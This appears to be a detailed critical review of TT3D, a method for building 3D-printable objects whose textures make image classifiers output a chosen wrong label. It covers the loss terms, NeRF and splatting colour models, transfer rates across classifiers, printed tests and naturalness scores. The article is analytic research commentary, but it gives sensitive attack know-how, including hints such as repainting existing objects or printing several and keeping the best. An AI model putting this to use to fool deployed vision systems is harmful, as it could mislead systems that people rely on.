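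The formula doesn't specify whether the square is summed or averaged over all pixel values, but TT3D almost certainly uses an average, because a sum would make the attack almost impossible. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by only 0.01 would add about 15 to the sum. Multiplied by $\beta$, that is 15,000, compared with a cross-entropy of about 7 at the start if the target's probability is then 0.001. With an average, the same change would add only 0.1 after multiplying by $\beta$.

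They name the other three terms without writing them out, but all three have standard forms. The Chamfer distance $R_{cd}$ measures how far apart two sets of points are. For every vertex of the altered mesh, it takes the squared distance to the nearest vertex of the original, and it then does the same in the other direction:

$$R_{cd} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{V}^*} \min_{b \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert a - b \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{V}} \min_{a \in \mathcal{V}^*} \lVert a - b \rVert^2$$

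Here $n$ is the number of vertices. The Chamfer distance heavily penalises movement away from the surface but hardly restrains movement along it, because each vertex only has to be near some original vertex, not its own old position. If a long row of vertices slid along by one place, almost all of them would land where a neighbour used to be, adding nothing to the distance.

Laplacian smoothing, $R_{lap}$, measures how far each vertex lies from the average position of its neighbours:

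$$R_{lap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big\lVert v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j \Big\rVert$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of vertex $i$. A vertex that sticks out by 0.3 above four neighbours on a flat surface adds 0.3 to the sum. Huang and colleagues use this term to stop the surface from passing through itself. The edge-length term averages the squared length of the triangles' sides:

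$$R_{edge} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. Stretching an edge from 0.1 to 0.3 raises its contribution from 0.01 to 0.09, so the term discourages long, thin triangles.

Laplacian smoothing and the edge-length term depend only on the altered mesh. Unlike the smoothing loss in *MeshAdv*, they are not zero for an untouched mesh. The unaltered corner of a box already adds to the Laplacian penalty, so the search can lower that penalty by rounding the corner off. Shrinking the mesh likewise lowers the edge-length term. The Chamfer distance and the image difference counteract both effects.

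| Penalty | What it discourages | Weight λ | β × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image difference | Visible change | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chamfer distance | Vertices leaving the original surface | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Laplacian smoothing | Spikes and folds | 0.001 | 1 |
| Edge length | Stretched triangles | 0.01 | 10 |

The weights look uneven because the terms have very different sizes. If the object is one unit wide and every vertex moves outwards by a thousandth of a unit, the squared distance is one millionth in each direction, or two millionths in total. The weighted penalty is then 6, nearly as much as the cross-entropy at the start of the attack. Moving 1% of the vertices ten times as far would give about the same penalty. If these assumptions about the formula and the scale are right, TT3D can make only slight changes of shape, or larger ones in a few places, so most of the attack has to come from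 the colours.

### Random views and picture effects

To prepare the object for the real world, TT3D applies random transformations at two stages. In the notation of EOT, the picture that the surrogate receives is

$$\hat{I}_v(\mathcal{M}_{adv}) = t\Big(S\big(\mathcal{V}^*, \mathcal{T}^*, \mathcal{F}, \rho(v)\big)\Big)$$

where $S$ is the renderer and $\mathcal{F}$ the list of triangles. The 3D transformation $\rho$ comes before rendering and varies the object's pose, its distance and the viewpoint. The 2D transformation $t$ comes afterwards and changes the finished picture, for example its contrast or sharpness.

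Both kinds affect the gradient. If $t$ reduces the contrast to 80%, the gradient on every pixel also falls to 80%. If it blurs the picture, each pixel's gradient spreads to its neighbours, and the blur averages out patterns of fine dots, so they contribute little. Blurring therefore pushes the search towards broad patterns, as the colour grid does. Some of TT3D's ability to transfer may come from these random effects rather than the NeRF, which would fit Byun and colleagues' results for flat images.

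Huang and colleagues do not state the ranges of the transformations. They mention colour differences as a problem for physical objects, but their examples don't include changes in the direction of the light, and the background stayed white throughout the search.

The search runs for 250 epochs, or rounds of optimisation. Huang and colleagues chose this number because the total loss levels off at about that point with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, and they say that stopping there prevents overfitting. The loss curve can show that the search has converged on the surrogate, but overfitting would appear only as a falling success rate on some other classifier.

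After the search, the colours are still stored only as grid entries and MLP weights, which a printer can't read. A program called XAtlas cuts the surface open and lays it flat. The researchers then copy each surface point's colour to the matching place on the flat image, producing an ordinary textured mesh.

### Gaussian splatting as an alternative

Newer attacks have begun to replace the NeRF with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe each blob by the function

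$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\Big)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the centre and $\Sigma$ describes the size, stretch and tilt. The function is 1 at the centre and falls off smoothly, to 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour. The reconstruction starts from a rough cloud of points, which software derives by matching details between the photographs, and then adjusts the blobs until their renderings resemble the pictures.

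To draw a picture, the program projects each blob onto the image as a flat, blurred ellipse, called a "splat", and blends the ellipses from front to back. It uses the same blending rule as a NeRF, in which each layer covers part of what lies behind it. Splatting is faster because it processes only the blobs, whereas a NeRF has to evaluate many points along every ray, including points in empty space.

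Lou and colleagues argue that slow rendering, limited fidelity and heavy memory use hold back NeRF-based attacks, including TT3D. The criticism about speed applies less strongly to TT3D. It uses the NeRF to reconstruct the object and look up colours, but during the attack it renders a mesh, which is fast.

Splatting also creates a problem that TT3D does not have. In the standard version, a blob's colour depends on the viewing direction, so that the model can reproduce reflections and highlights. For example, if a blob's brightness is $0.5 + 0.3\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the viewing direction and a line pointing left along the surface, its brightness is 0.71 from 45 degrees to the left and 0.29 from 45 degrees to the right. An attack could exploit this by showing each camera the pattern that works best from its side, but nobody can paint a surface that does this. Lou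 and colleagues found this inconsistency in their own earlier attack, PGA.

*R-PGA* corrects this by giving each blob physical properties, including base colour, roughness and metallic shine, and computing the lighting separately. The attack can then change the base colour, which is the same from every side, while the simulated light varies.

This separation addresses a weakness that TT3D probably shares with other methods that copy colours from pictures. If one side of the object was in shadow when it was photographed, the colour grid stores a darker colour there. The printed object would then have that shadow in its paint, and the room's lighting would add real shadows on top.

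It isn't clear that splatting would help with targeted transfer. A blob's colour affects the patch it covers, somewhat like an entry in TT3D's grid, but standard splatting has nothing like the MLP weights, which affect the whole object. With very small blobs, the attacker would almost be colouring single points, which should make overfitting more likely by Huang and colleagues' reasoning. *R-PGA* doesn't test this because it is designed to hide vehicles from detectors, so any missed detection counts as success.

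## How well do TT3D's objects fool unseen classifiers?

In simulation, unseen classifiers give TT3D's objects the chosen label in about half to two-thirds of views, depending on which surrogate classifier the attack used. The rate is about 3% when the attack colours the mesh directly. TT3D's rate is high for a targeted attack on unseen classifiers, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from working inside the NeRF, because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

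### The objects and the classifiers

Ruan and colleagues built IM3D to train and test classifiers that recognise an object from any angle. It covers 100 ImageNet classes. Some other multi-view collections are larger but cover fewer classes. CO3D, for example, has 18,600 objects in 50 classes. Using ImageNet classes is useful for testing an attack because each object's correct label is one that an ordinary classifier can give.

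Huang and colleagues picked 100 of these objects at random from 30 classes and gave each a random ImageNet label as its target. They ran the attack once with ResNet-101 as the surrogate and once with DenseNet-121. They rendered every finished object from 100 random views and tested the images on 11 classifiers, including the two surrogates. Each success rate should therefore be based on 10,000 images, and each run has ten unseen classifiers.

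The 10,000 pictures are not independent tests, though. All 100 pictures of an object share one texture and one target, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the success rates of single objects have a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $n$ objects has a standard error of about

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the simulated objects of Athalye and colleagues, $s$ was 21.7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues don't report $s$ for their objects. If it were 30 points, the standard error for 100 objects would be 3 points, which is small compared with the gap between 3% and 65% but not compared with some of the differences below.

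The TT3D paper also doesn't report how classifiers label the unaltered objects. Many of those labels would be wrong. In a follow-up paper, Ruan and colleagues tested models that match images with text on ordinary IM3D pictures. One version of CLIP labelled 66.6% of them correctly, and the best model, a version of BLIP-2, labelled 83.8% correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right only 9% of the time on unaltered objects seen from the worst camera angles they could find. Such mistakes hardly affect the targeted success rate, since unaltered objects seldom receive a randomly chosen target label.

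### Success rates on ten unseen classifiers

The table gives the percentage of views that each classifier gave the target label. The "Direct" baseline changes the vertex colours themselves. "MLP only" and "grid only" are versions of TT3D that change only the named part of the NeRF's colour model. The averages in the last row exclude the surrogate.

| Victim | Direct (ResNet-101) | MLP only (ResNet-101) | Grid only (ResNet-101) | TT3D (ResNet-101) | Direct (DenseNet-121) | TT3D (DenseNet-121) |
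|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.9 | 40.5 | 64.9 | 78.9 | 1.1 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.9 (surrogate) | 56.9 (surrogate) | 80.9 (surrogate) | 89.0 (surrogate) | 2.2 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.7 | 43.9 | 70.5 | 79.0 | 2.6 | 59.6 |
| VGG-16 | 1.6 | 26.3 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 1.7 | 57.6 |
| VGG-19 | 0.8 | 22.9 | 37.3 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.8 | 27.8 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 2.8 | 43.8 |
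| DenseNet-121 | 3.5 | 56.2 | 80.6 | 89.1 | 99.1 (surrogate) | 96.7 (surrogate) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2.2 | 25.3 | 42.5 | 58.7 | 3.9 | 40.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 40.2 | 57.7 | 1.4 | 45.1 |
| Swin-B | 2.9 | 28.8 | 50.1 | 69.8 | 2.7 | 55.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.4 | 35.4 | 48.7 | 55.8 | 1.7 | 36.5 |
| Average of ten unseen | 3.3 | 33.0 | 52.9 | 65.4 | 2.2 | 51.1 |

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the MLP-only version averaged 19.4% and the grid-only version 31.9%.

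With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, TT3D's average success rate is still 62.0% when its close relatives ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are excluded, so they don't account for the high average. Its lowest rate is 51.5%, on VGG-19, so the method did not fail badly on any of the ten classifiers. DenseNet-121 is a worse surrogate. Objects made with it fool their own surrogate more often than those made with ResNet-101 do (96.7% against 89.0%), but they do worse on every other classifier.

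It looks odd that the ResNet-101 objects fooled DenseNet-121 slightly more often than they fooled ResNet-101 itself. The rates for the two classifiers are also less than one point apart in the MLP-only and grid-only versions. Flat-image attacks made with a ResNet also fooled DenseNet-121 often, but never as often as they fooled that ResNet. Huang and colleagues don't comment on the similarity, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table. Leaving DenseNet-121 out lowers TT3D's average only to 62.8%.

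TT3D reached 55.8% on ViT, while the best attack in the earlier table, from Wang and colleagues' benchmark of flat images, reached 41.5%. This doesn't show that objects are easier to attack than flat images, because the benchmark limits the change to each pixel value to 16 steps out of 255, whereas TT3D only penalises large changes. TT3D's test pictures also show one object on a white background, so no other objects or scenery can influence the classifier.

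The success rate also depends on how much visible change the attacker accepts. Huang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-101 attack with the weight on the penalties set to a tenth of its usual value and to ten times that value. The rate was above 80% on most of the classifiers with the lower weight, and it fell but stayed above 30% on every classifier with the higher one. The 65.4% is for the usual weight, which they chose as a compromise.

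### How much does changing the shape add?

Huang and colleagues also ran TT3D without moving any vertices. The ResNet-101 objects then averaged 61.1% on the unseen classifiers, so the shape changes added 4.3 points. More than a third of that gain came from DenseNet-121, where the rate rose from 73.0% to 89.1%. The average gain on the other nine classifiers was 3.0 points, with 0.4 on ResNet-152. On the surrogate, the shape changes lowered the rate from 91.6% to 89.0%.

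The DenseNet-121 objects provide better evidence. Their average rose from 44.7% to 51.1%, with gains on all ten classifiers, from 0.9 points on ViT to 11.0 on VGG-16. Both versions presumably used the same objects, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. But a gain of 4 to 6 points is close enough to the likely sampling error that its exact size means little.

*SABER* (2026), which optimises 3D objects to disturb the object detectors of self-driving cars, also found that colour matters far more than shape. The usual score for such detectors is mean average precision, which falls as they miss objects or report false ones. With an unoptimised object, the score was 0.263. Optimising only the shape lowered it to 0.252, only the colours to 0.136, and both to 0.130. Colour alone achieved about 96% of the combined drop.

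An attacker could keep most of TT3D's success without changing an object's shape. They could then repaint an existing object instead of printing a new one, though nobody has tested TT3D that way.

### Other renderers

The main test used Nvdiffrast, the same renderer as the search. Huang and colleagues also rendered the finished objects in MeshLab and Blender, which the search never used. The table gives the success rate on the surrogate and the average over the ten unseen classifiers.

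| Renderer | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Unseen | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% | 88.8% | 35.3% |

The TT3D paper reports "no significant performance degradation", but its own results contradict this. The average success rate on unseen classifiers fell by 12 to 18 percentage points, a loss of 23% to 31% of the attack's successes. The loss was much larger for some pairs of source and unseen classifiers. For objects made using ResNet-101, the success rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 89.1% to 51.2% in MeshLab. EfficientNet-B0, however, gave the target label almost as often in MeshLab as before.

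The surrogate's result doesn't predict these losses well. The ResNet-101 objects lost only 5 points on the surrogate in Blender and 28 in MeshLab, but on unseen classifiers they lost about the same in both programs. The search may push an object well inside the surrogate's region for the target class but leave it closer to the edge of that region in other classifiers, where a slight change in the picture is enough to lose the label. That would explain the result in Blender but not the large loss on the surrogate in MeshLab.

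The Blender test also seems to have been much smaller than the main one. For the DenseNet-121 objects, all eleven of its percentages match a whole number of pictures out of 640, to two decimal places. Only about one in sixteen two-decimal percentages does, so eleven matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The test probably used 640 pictures per classifier, perhaps 32 views of each of 20 objects. If so, the standard error could be nearly 7 points, and some of the apparent loss could come from a different selection of objects.

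Even after these losses, TT3D held up far better under a change of renderer than *MeshAdv* did. But Xiao and colleagues ran the *MeshAdv* test on objects altered only in shape and optimised for a single fixed view, so most of the difference may come from the test setup. Huang and colleagues did not test their own baseline in MeshLab or Blender.

### Was the baseline a fair one?

To strengthen their *MeshAdv* baseline, Huang and colleagues changed both the colours and positions of the vertices. They also put no limit on the colour changes, "to further accentuate the limitations of this method".

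Removing a limit normally helps an attacker. However, the limit on colour in *MeshAdv* was not a cap on the size of the change. It was a penalty on roughness in the rendered picture:

$$L_{smooth} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert I_i - I_q \rVert^2$$

where $I_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of the four pixels next to it. Take a plain grey surface on which the attacker brightens 100 pixels by 0.1. If the pixels are scattered, each differs from its four neighbours. The formula counts every pair twice, so each pixel adds $8 \times 0.01 = 0.08$, and all 100 add 8. If they form a block of 10 by 10, only the 40 pairs along its border differ, and the block adds 0.8. The penalty makes speckles ten times as expensive as a patch of the same area.

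Huang and colleagues don't say explicitly that they dropped this smoothness penalty, but "no limitations" suggests they did, and they describe the baseline's textures as nonsensical noise. If they dropped it, the baseline lost the only part of *MeshAdv* that discouraged the patterns most likely to be peculiar to a single classifier. TT3D has no smoothness penalty on colour either, and its image penalty would penalise the scattered pixels and the block equally, but its colour grid makes speckles hard to produce. The comparison is therefore between an attack strongly biased towards smooth patterns and one with no such bias. A simple penalty might add some of that bias without a NeRF.

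Simply capping the size of the change would probably help less. TT3D transfers better when it is allowed to change more, so the size of the baseline's changes probably doesn't explain why the baseline failed, even though its pictures differ from the originals by about 52 steps out of 255 (root mean square), compared with about 10 for TT3D. The textures in *Tex3D*, which make robots fail at their tasks, also transferred better between robot models as the limit on the colour change rose from 16 to 32 to 64 steps. At 64 steps, an added penalty on visible change made them slightly less effective.

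Huang and colleagues also don't report giving the baseline any of the techniques that helped targeted attacks on flat images transfer, such as the logit loss, several surrogates or Byun and colleagues' varied renderings. Those attacks transferred better while still changing pixels directly, so this baseline's failure is weak evidence that direct colouring has to fail.

Neither TT3D nor the baseline uses the logit loss or several surrogates, so both attacks might improve with them. Nobody has reported how large the gap between the two would then be. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the baseline's search included the same random blur and contrast changes as TT3D's. If only TT3D had them, part of its advantage would come from those changes.

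Two other comparisons are missing. Huang and colleagues did not test the attack behind the printed turtle and baseball, the only other targeted attack in their list of earlier 3D methods. They also left out attacks that paint a flat texture map and wrap it around a car, because these are untargeted attacks on detectors, though they acknowledge that this approach improves transfer "to some extent". An attacker could use these methods with a classifier and a target label instead, and the result would show whether a texture map already avoids most of the overfitting.

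### Why does working inside the NeRF help?

The MLP-only and grid-only versions are better evidence than the baseline because they presumably share TT3D's views, penalties and loss. Both transferred about ten times as well as direct colouring, or better.

Of the three versions, the MLP-only one had the largest proportional drop in its rate between the surrogate and the unseen classifiers. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, its average on unseen classifiers was 58% of its rate on the surrogate, compared with 65% for the grid-only version and 73% for the full method. With DenseNet-121, the figures were 33%, 36% and 53%. These results do not support the simplest account of overfitting, in which an attack transfers better because it has fewer numbers to adjust. The colour MLP is small, so on that account the MLP-only version should have had the smallest drop.

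These ratios don't account for how far the target class leads on the surrogate, and a narrow lead is less likely to carry over to other classifiers. The MLP-only version reached only 57% to 58% success on its surrogates, so it may have been too weak to push the target's logit very high. Comparing the attacks at equal logits on the surrogate would distinguish a strong attack from one that depends less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

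Huang and colleagues suggest that the grid works better than the MLP because it captures spatial relationships, which is plausible, but they don't test it. The cleanest control would change the vertex colours directly and keep everything else in TT3D the same, including the penalties, the random views and the picture effects. If the resulting objects still failed to fool other classifiers, the way TT3D represents colour would explain its transfer. A second control could replace the NeRF's colours with a coarse or blurred texture map. If this fooled other classifiers as well as TT3D does, the attacker would need the NeRF only to reconstruct the object, and smoothness would explain the transfer.

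Neither control appears in the paper or its supplement. The experiments do show that this combination of NeRF colours, penalties and random views transfers well, and that the full method outperforms either half alone.

### Newer classifiers and other research groups

All eleven classifiers use architectures from 2014 to 2021. The most recent, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, are the only transformers. Huang and colleagues name the architectures but not the trained weights, and newer weights can be harder to attack. TT3D's 65.4% could therefore be too high for the same architectures with current weights, and it is weak evidence of how well TT3D would fool the large multimodal models that many products now use.

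Nobody seems to have independently replicated TT3D's results, although the code is public. Four of the six researchers behind TT3D also helped build IM3D, which supplied the test objects. Such overlap is common and doesn't imply a fault, but testing on objects from another source would be a useful check, especially photographed ones.

Later work on similar attacks provides little evidence of how well TT3D's objects fool unseen classifiers. Green and colleagues compared their image noise with two standard attacks on flat images, not with TT3D, and Lou and colleagues attacked vehicle detectors rather than classifiers.

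The closest later attack is *AdvIRL* (Nguyen, Ergezer and Green, 2024). It also alters reconstructed objects in Instant-NGP, but it treats the classifier as a black box and uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In two of its targeted attacks, the classifier labelled a banana as a slug and a truck as a cannon. But this method needs feedback from a model, and fooling that model would not show that the objects also fool others.

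## Do the printed objects work, and do they still look like the original?

TT3D's objects can still fool classifiers after printing. Huang and colleagues printed 20 of them, ten made with ResNet-101 as the surrogate and ten with DenseNet-121, and filmed each against three backgrounds. The surrogates gave the target label in 76.45% to 91.55% of video frames, and the unseen classifiers in 21.20% to 90.40%. It is less clear whether the objects still look like the originals, because the only evidence is image-similarity scores.

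### Ten objects or 2,000 frames?

For each recording, the researchers put the object on a surface and moved a smartphone slowly around it for about 20 seconds. They took ten frames per second, or about 200 per object and background, so each success rate in the table covers about 2,000 frames of ten objects. The averages are over the ten classifiers that the attack did not use.

| Surrogate | Background | On the surrogate | Average unseen | Lowest unseen | Highest unseen |
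|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | B-1 | 81.30% | 50.7% | 31.25% (VGG-16) | 80.20% (ResNet-152) |
| ResNet-101 | B-2 | 76.45% | 44.4% | 21.35% (VGG-16) | 63.20% (Swin-B) |
| ResNet-101 | B-3 | 91.55% | 59.9% | 29.60% (VGG-16) | 90.40% (DenseNet-121) |
| DenseNet-121 | B-1 | 79.30% | 32.8% | 21.20% (ViT-B/16) | 43.20% (Swin-B) |
| DenseNet-121 | B-2 | 83.25% | 39.3% | 31.85% (ViT-B/16) | 62.25% (Swin-B) |
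| DenseNet-121 | B-3 | 84.50% | 42.2% | 29.80% (ViT-B/16) | 77.30% (Swin-B) |

Over the three backgrounds, the printed ResNet-101 objects average 51.6% on unseen classifiers, and the printed DenseNet-121 objects average 38.1%. These averages are 13 to 14 points lower than in simulation, where they were 65.4% and 51.1%. The drop is about as large as the one from switching to MeshLab or Blender, which is surprisingly small given that the printer, camera, light and background all changed at once.

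The loss varied widely by model, though. For the ResNet-101 objects, the rate on Swin-B fell only from 69.8% in simulation to 67.9% in print, while the rate on VGG-16 fell from 58.3% to 27.4% and the rate on EfficientNet-B0 from 58.7% to 29.9%.

The 2,000 frames make these percentages look more precise than they are. A full turn in 200 frames means that neighbouring frames are about 1.8 degrees and a tenth of a second apart. They show nearly the same picture, so if one succeeds, the next almost certainly does too. Even frames from opposite sides share the object's target and the quality of its print. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information:

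$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number per object, and $\rho$ the correlation between two frames of the same object. Suppose the average success rate is 50% and the rates for individual objects have a standard deviation of 30 points. Then $\rho$ is $0.3^2 / (0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.36$, and the 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 28 independent ones. The standard error is 9.5 points, compared with 1.1 if every frame were independent. Only adding objects would reduce this error much, because even an hour of film per object can't raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $10/0.36$, which is also about 28.

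With only ten objects per surrogate, chance could easily produce the 13.5-point gap between the two surrogates. The gap is probably real, though, because the simulation found a gap of 14 points with 100 objects. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose which objects to print, and they don't give results for individual objects. If the rates differ widely between objects, an attacker could print several and keep the best.

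Comparisons between backgrounds are more reliable because the objects stay the same. For the ResNet-101 objects, the rate on ResNet-50 was 42.35% against B-2 and 84.70% against B-3. On MobileNet-v2, it was higher against B-2 (59.65%) than against B-3 (36.60%). No background was the easiest for every classifier. TT3D's search used only white backgrounds, so it could not adjust the objects for differences between backgrounds. Each background also required a new recording, so slight changes in camera path or lighting could explain some of the difference.

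### No unaltered prints

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports results for printed copies of the unaltered objects. Athalye and colleagues did make such controls for their turtle and baseball.

The missing controls don't weaken the main result much. A classifier seldom gives an object a random target label by chance, so frames labelled "stove" are good evidence that the altered texture works. But without controls, we can't tell how much printing itself contributes to the misclassification. If VGG-16 already classifies a printed loaf with its ordinary colours unreliably, the altered loaf is easier to push towards the target label. A control would also show whether the background contributes, as a kitchen worktop might when the target is "stove".

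The physical results also omit the labels the classifiers gave in the other frames. A frame not classified as "stove" may have been classified as "bread" or as something else, and the difference matters for a system that relies on recognising bread. The physical test did not include objects from the direct-colouring baseline, so TT3D's advantage over that baseline has been shown only in simulation.

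### What the similarity scores measure

To support the claim that the objects look natural, Huang and colleagues report three scores that compare two pictures:

- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small matching areas, and is 1 for identical pictures.
- PSNR, which also measured the quality of the reconstructions, is higher when the pixel error is lower.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a neural network computes from each picture, and is 0 for identical ones.

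The table gives the scores for the ResNet-101 objects at three values of the penalty weight $\beta$. It also gives the root-mean-square error, converted from PSNR, on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Version | SSIM | PSNR | Error in steps | LPIPS | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reconstruction | 0.9821 | 39.00 | 2.9 | 0.0293 | – |
| TT3D, β = 10,000 | 0.9486 | 33.26 | 5.5 | 0.0874 | Above 30% on every classifier |
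| TT3D, β = 1,000 | 0.9039 | 27.96 | 10.2 | 0.1153 | 65.4% on average (unseen) |
| TT3D, β = 100 | 0.8741 | 22.54 | 19.0 | 0.1447 | Above 80% on most classifiers |
| Direct colouring | 0.8259 | 13.79 | 52.1 | 0.1912 | 3.3% on average (unseen) |

An attacker can get a closer likeness to the original by raising $\beta$. Each tenfold rise roughly halves the pixel error but also lowers the attack's success rate.

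Every version of TT3D beats direct colouring on all three scores, partly because the researchers had removed that baseline's limit on colour changes. TT3D's image penalty, by contrast, directly limits the pixel error that PSNR measures. A good PSNR therefore shows that the penalty worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the object looks natural.

The scores may also make the objects seem closer to the originals than they are if the researchers calculated them over whole pictures with a white background, because white pixels match perfectly whatever the attack does. If the object filled a third of the picture, an overall error of 10.2 steps would mean an error of 17.7 steps on the object itself, and an overall SSIM of 0.90 would mean about 0.71 on the object.

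The version of LPIPS used here takes its features from VGG, the family of classifiers that TT3D's objects fool in more than half of simulated views. An altered texture could therefore raise the LPIPS score a great deal even if people see only a small difference. The scores also cover only computer renderings, not the printed objects, where errors in the printer's colours add to the changes the attack made on purpose.

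### Would people find the objects natural?

Huang and colleagues report no test with people, a common omission in this field. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. In twenty of them, the researchers stressed that their attack looked natural or stealthy. Eleven of those twenty papers had no experiment to support this, and only five included a test on people.

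Li and colleagues asked 126 people to rate pictures of cars in a driving simulator from 1 to 5 for naturalness. Some cars were unaltered and others carried one of five published attacks. The unaltered cars averaged only 3.93, so an altered object's rating means little without the original's for comparison. The highest-rated attack, *MeshAdv*, averaged 2.77. *MeshAdv* is also the method behind the TT3D paper's baseline, whose textures Huang and colleagues dismiss as noise, so how natural a method looks evidently depends a lot on its settings.

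Li and colleagues also checked whether the usual scores ranked the pictures in the same order as people did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Simulated cars | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |

SSIM does best of the three, but its correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's rankings. The correlation for LPIPS changes sign between the two sets of pictures, so it must be in the wrong direction for one of them. Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to judge the naturalness of physical attacks, although they accept SSIM as a fallback. Their own predictor, trained on the human ratings, reached 0.75 on the simulated cars and 0.43 on the real photographs.

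These correlations may be too pessimistic for TT3D. The car pictures vary in distance, angle and lighting, which all affected the ratings, whereas TT3D's image penalty compares matching views of one object. But the people in the study rated each picture without an original next to it, and a passer-by who comes across an adversarial loaf has no original to compare it with either. They notice it if it looks odd for a loaf, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

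A large change can also look natural. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), a study of attacks disguised as natural styles, 130 people judged whether individual pictures were "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% of the pictures made with the study's method, AdvCam, which doesn't limit the size of the change. They accepted 77.3% of those with faint noise from a standard attack and 19.0% of those with an adversarial patch. A pixel-by-pixel score would rate AdvCam's pictures as much less similar to the originals than the pictures with faint noise.

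All three kinds of picture in that test were adversarial, so it gives no rate for unaltered ones. When Li and colleagues tested AdvCam in their own study, people rated it far below a clean car. Their version disguised the attack as a picture of Pikachu, a cartoon character, and its rating rose by 6% when they used a picture of a cat instead. A disguise has to suit the object, since even a well-drawn cartoon looks deliberate on a car door, while rust looks natural on an old sign.

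*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage to traffic signs, has a better design for such a test. Its 32 participants rated real signs alongside signs altered by three methods. TT3D could be tested the same way, with printed pairs of altered and unaltered objects. In the traffic sign paper, a stronger change also raised the attack's success and lowered the SSIM, which is the same trade-off that $\beta$ controls in TT3D.

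### When is the object ambiguous?

Huang and colleagues write that at every value of $\beta$ the altered objects have "semantically meaningful textures" instead of noise, which they consider more natural. But *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, which deals with flat images, calls a generator's target-like patterns more suspicious than noise. Both judgments are the researchers' own impressions. They may be compatible, since faint noise is easier to overlook than strong noise, and the noise on the flat images is limited to 16 steps per pixel, while the noise on the baseline's meshes averages 52.

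Huang and colleagues don't say what the textures represent. Targeted attacks on flat images often produce recognisable features of the target class, so a loaf meant to be classified as a stove might have something like burner rings or knobs. The more clearly people can see those features, the less surprising it is that a classifier labels the loaf a stove.

Athalye and colleagues require an object to remain identifiable as its original class, which only people can judge. A forced choice between "bread" and "stove", like the one in the *MeshAdv* study, would not show whether people notice the painted stove, so an open question would reveal more. If people answer "bread" and can't guess the target, the classifier's error is hidden from them. If they answer "bread painted like a stove", the classifier has responded to a real feature but has to pick one label for an object that fits two. If they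 answer "a toy stove", the attacker has made a different object.

The middle case is still a failure for a system that needs to find bread. But it is weaker evidence that models respond to features people can't see, and it is less useful to an attacker, because the method's advantage over cruder ones depends on people not noticing. A sensible way to separate the cases is to ask people who haven't been told the target to name it from the object. Nobody has reported such a test for TT3D.

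Classifiers may also respond to visible features that people discount. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, and no cat was among its top three answers. People can see the elephant skin too, but they tend to label such pictures by shape. If TT3D works in this way, its objects exploit a difference in how much weight people and classifiers give to the same visible features.

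Later work disputes how strong the preference for texture is. According to *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), the test pictures contained far more texture than shape because the texture also filled the background. When the researchers turned the background white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

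Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much 20 people and several classifiers kept of their original accuracy.

| What the researchers removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture, by smoothing | – | 80% | – |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid | – | 83% | – |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% |

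They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small parts and contours, and that better training reduces the dependence.

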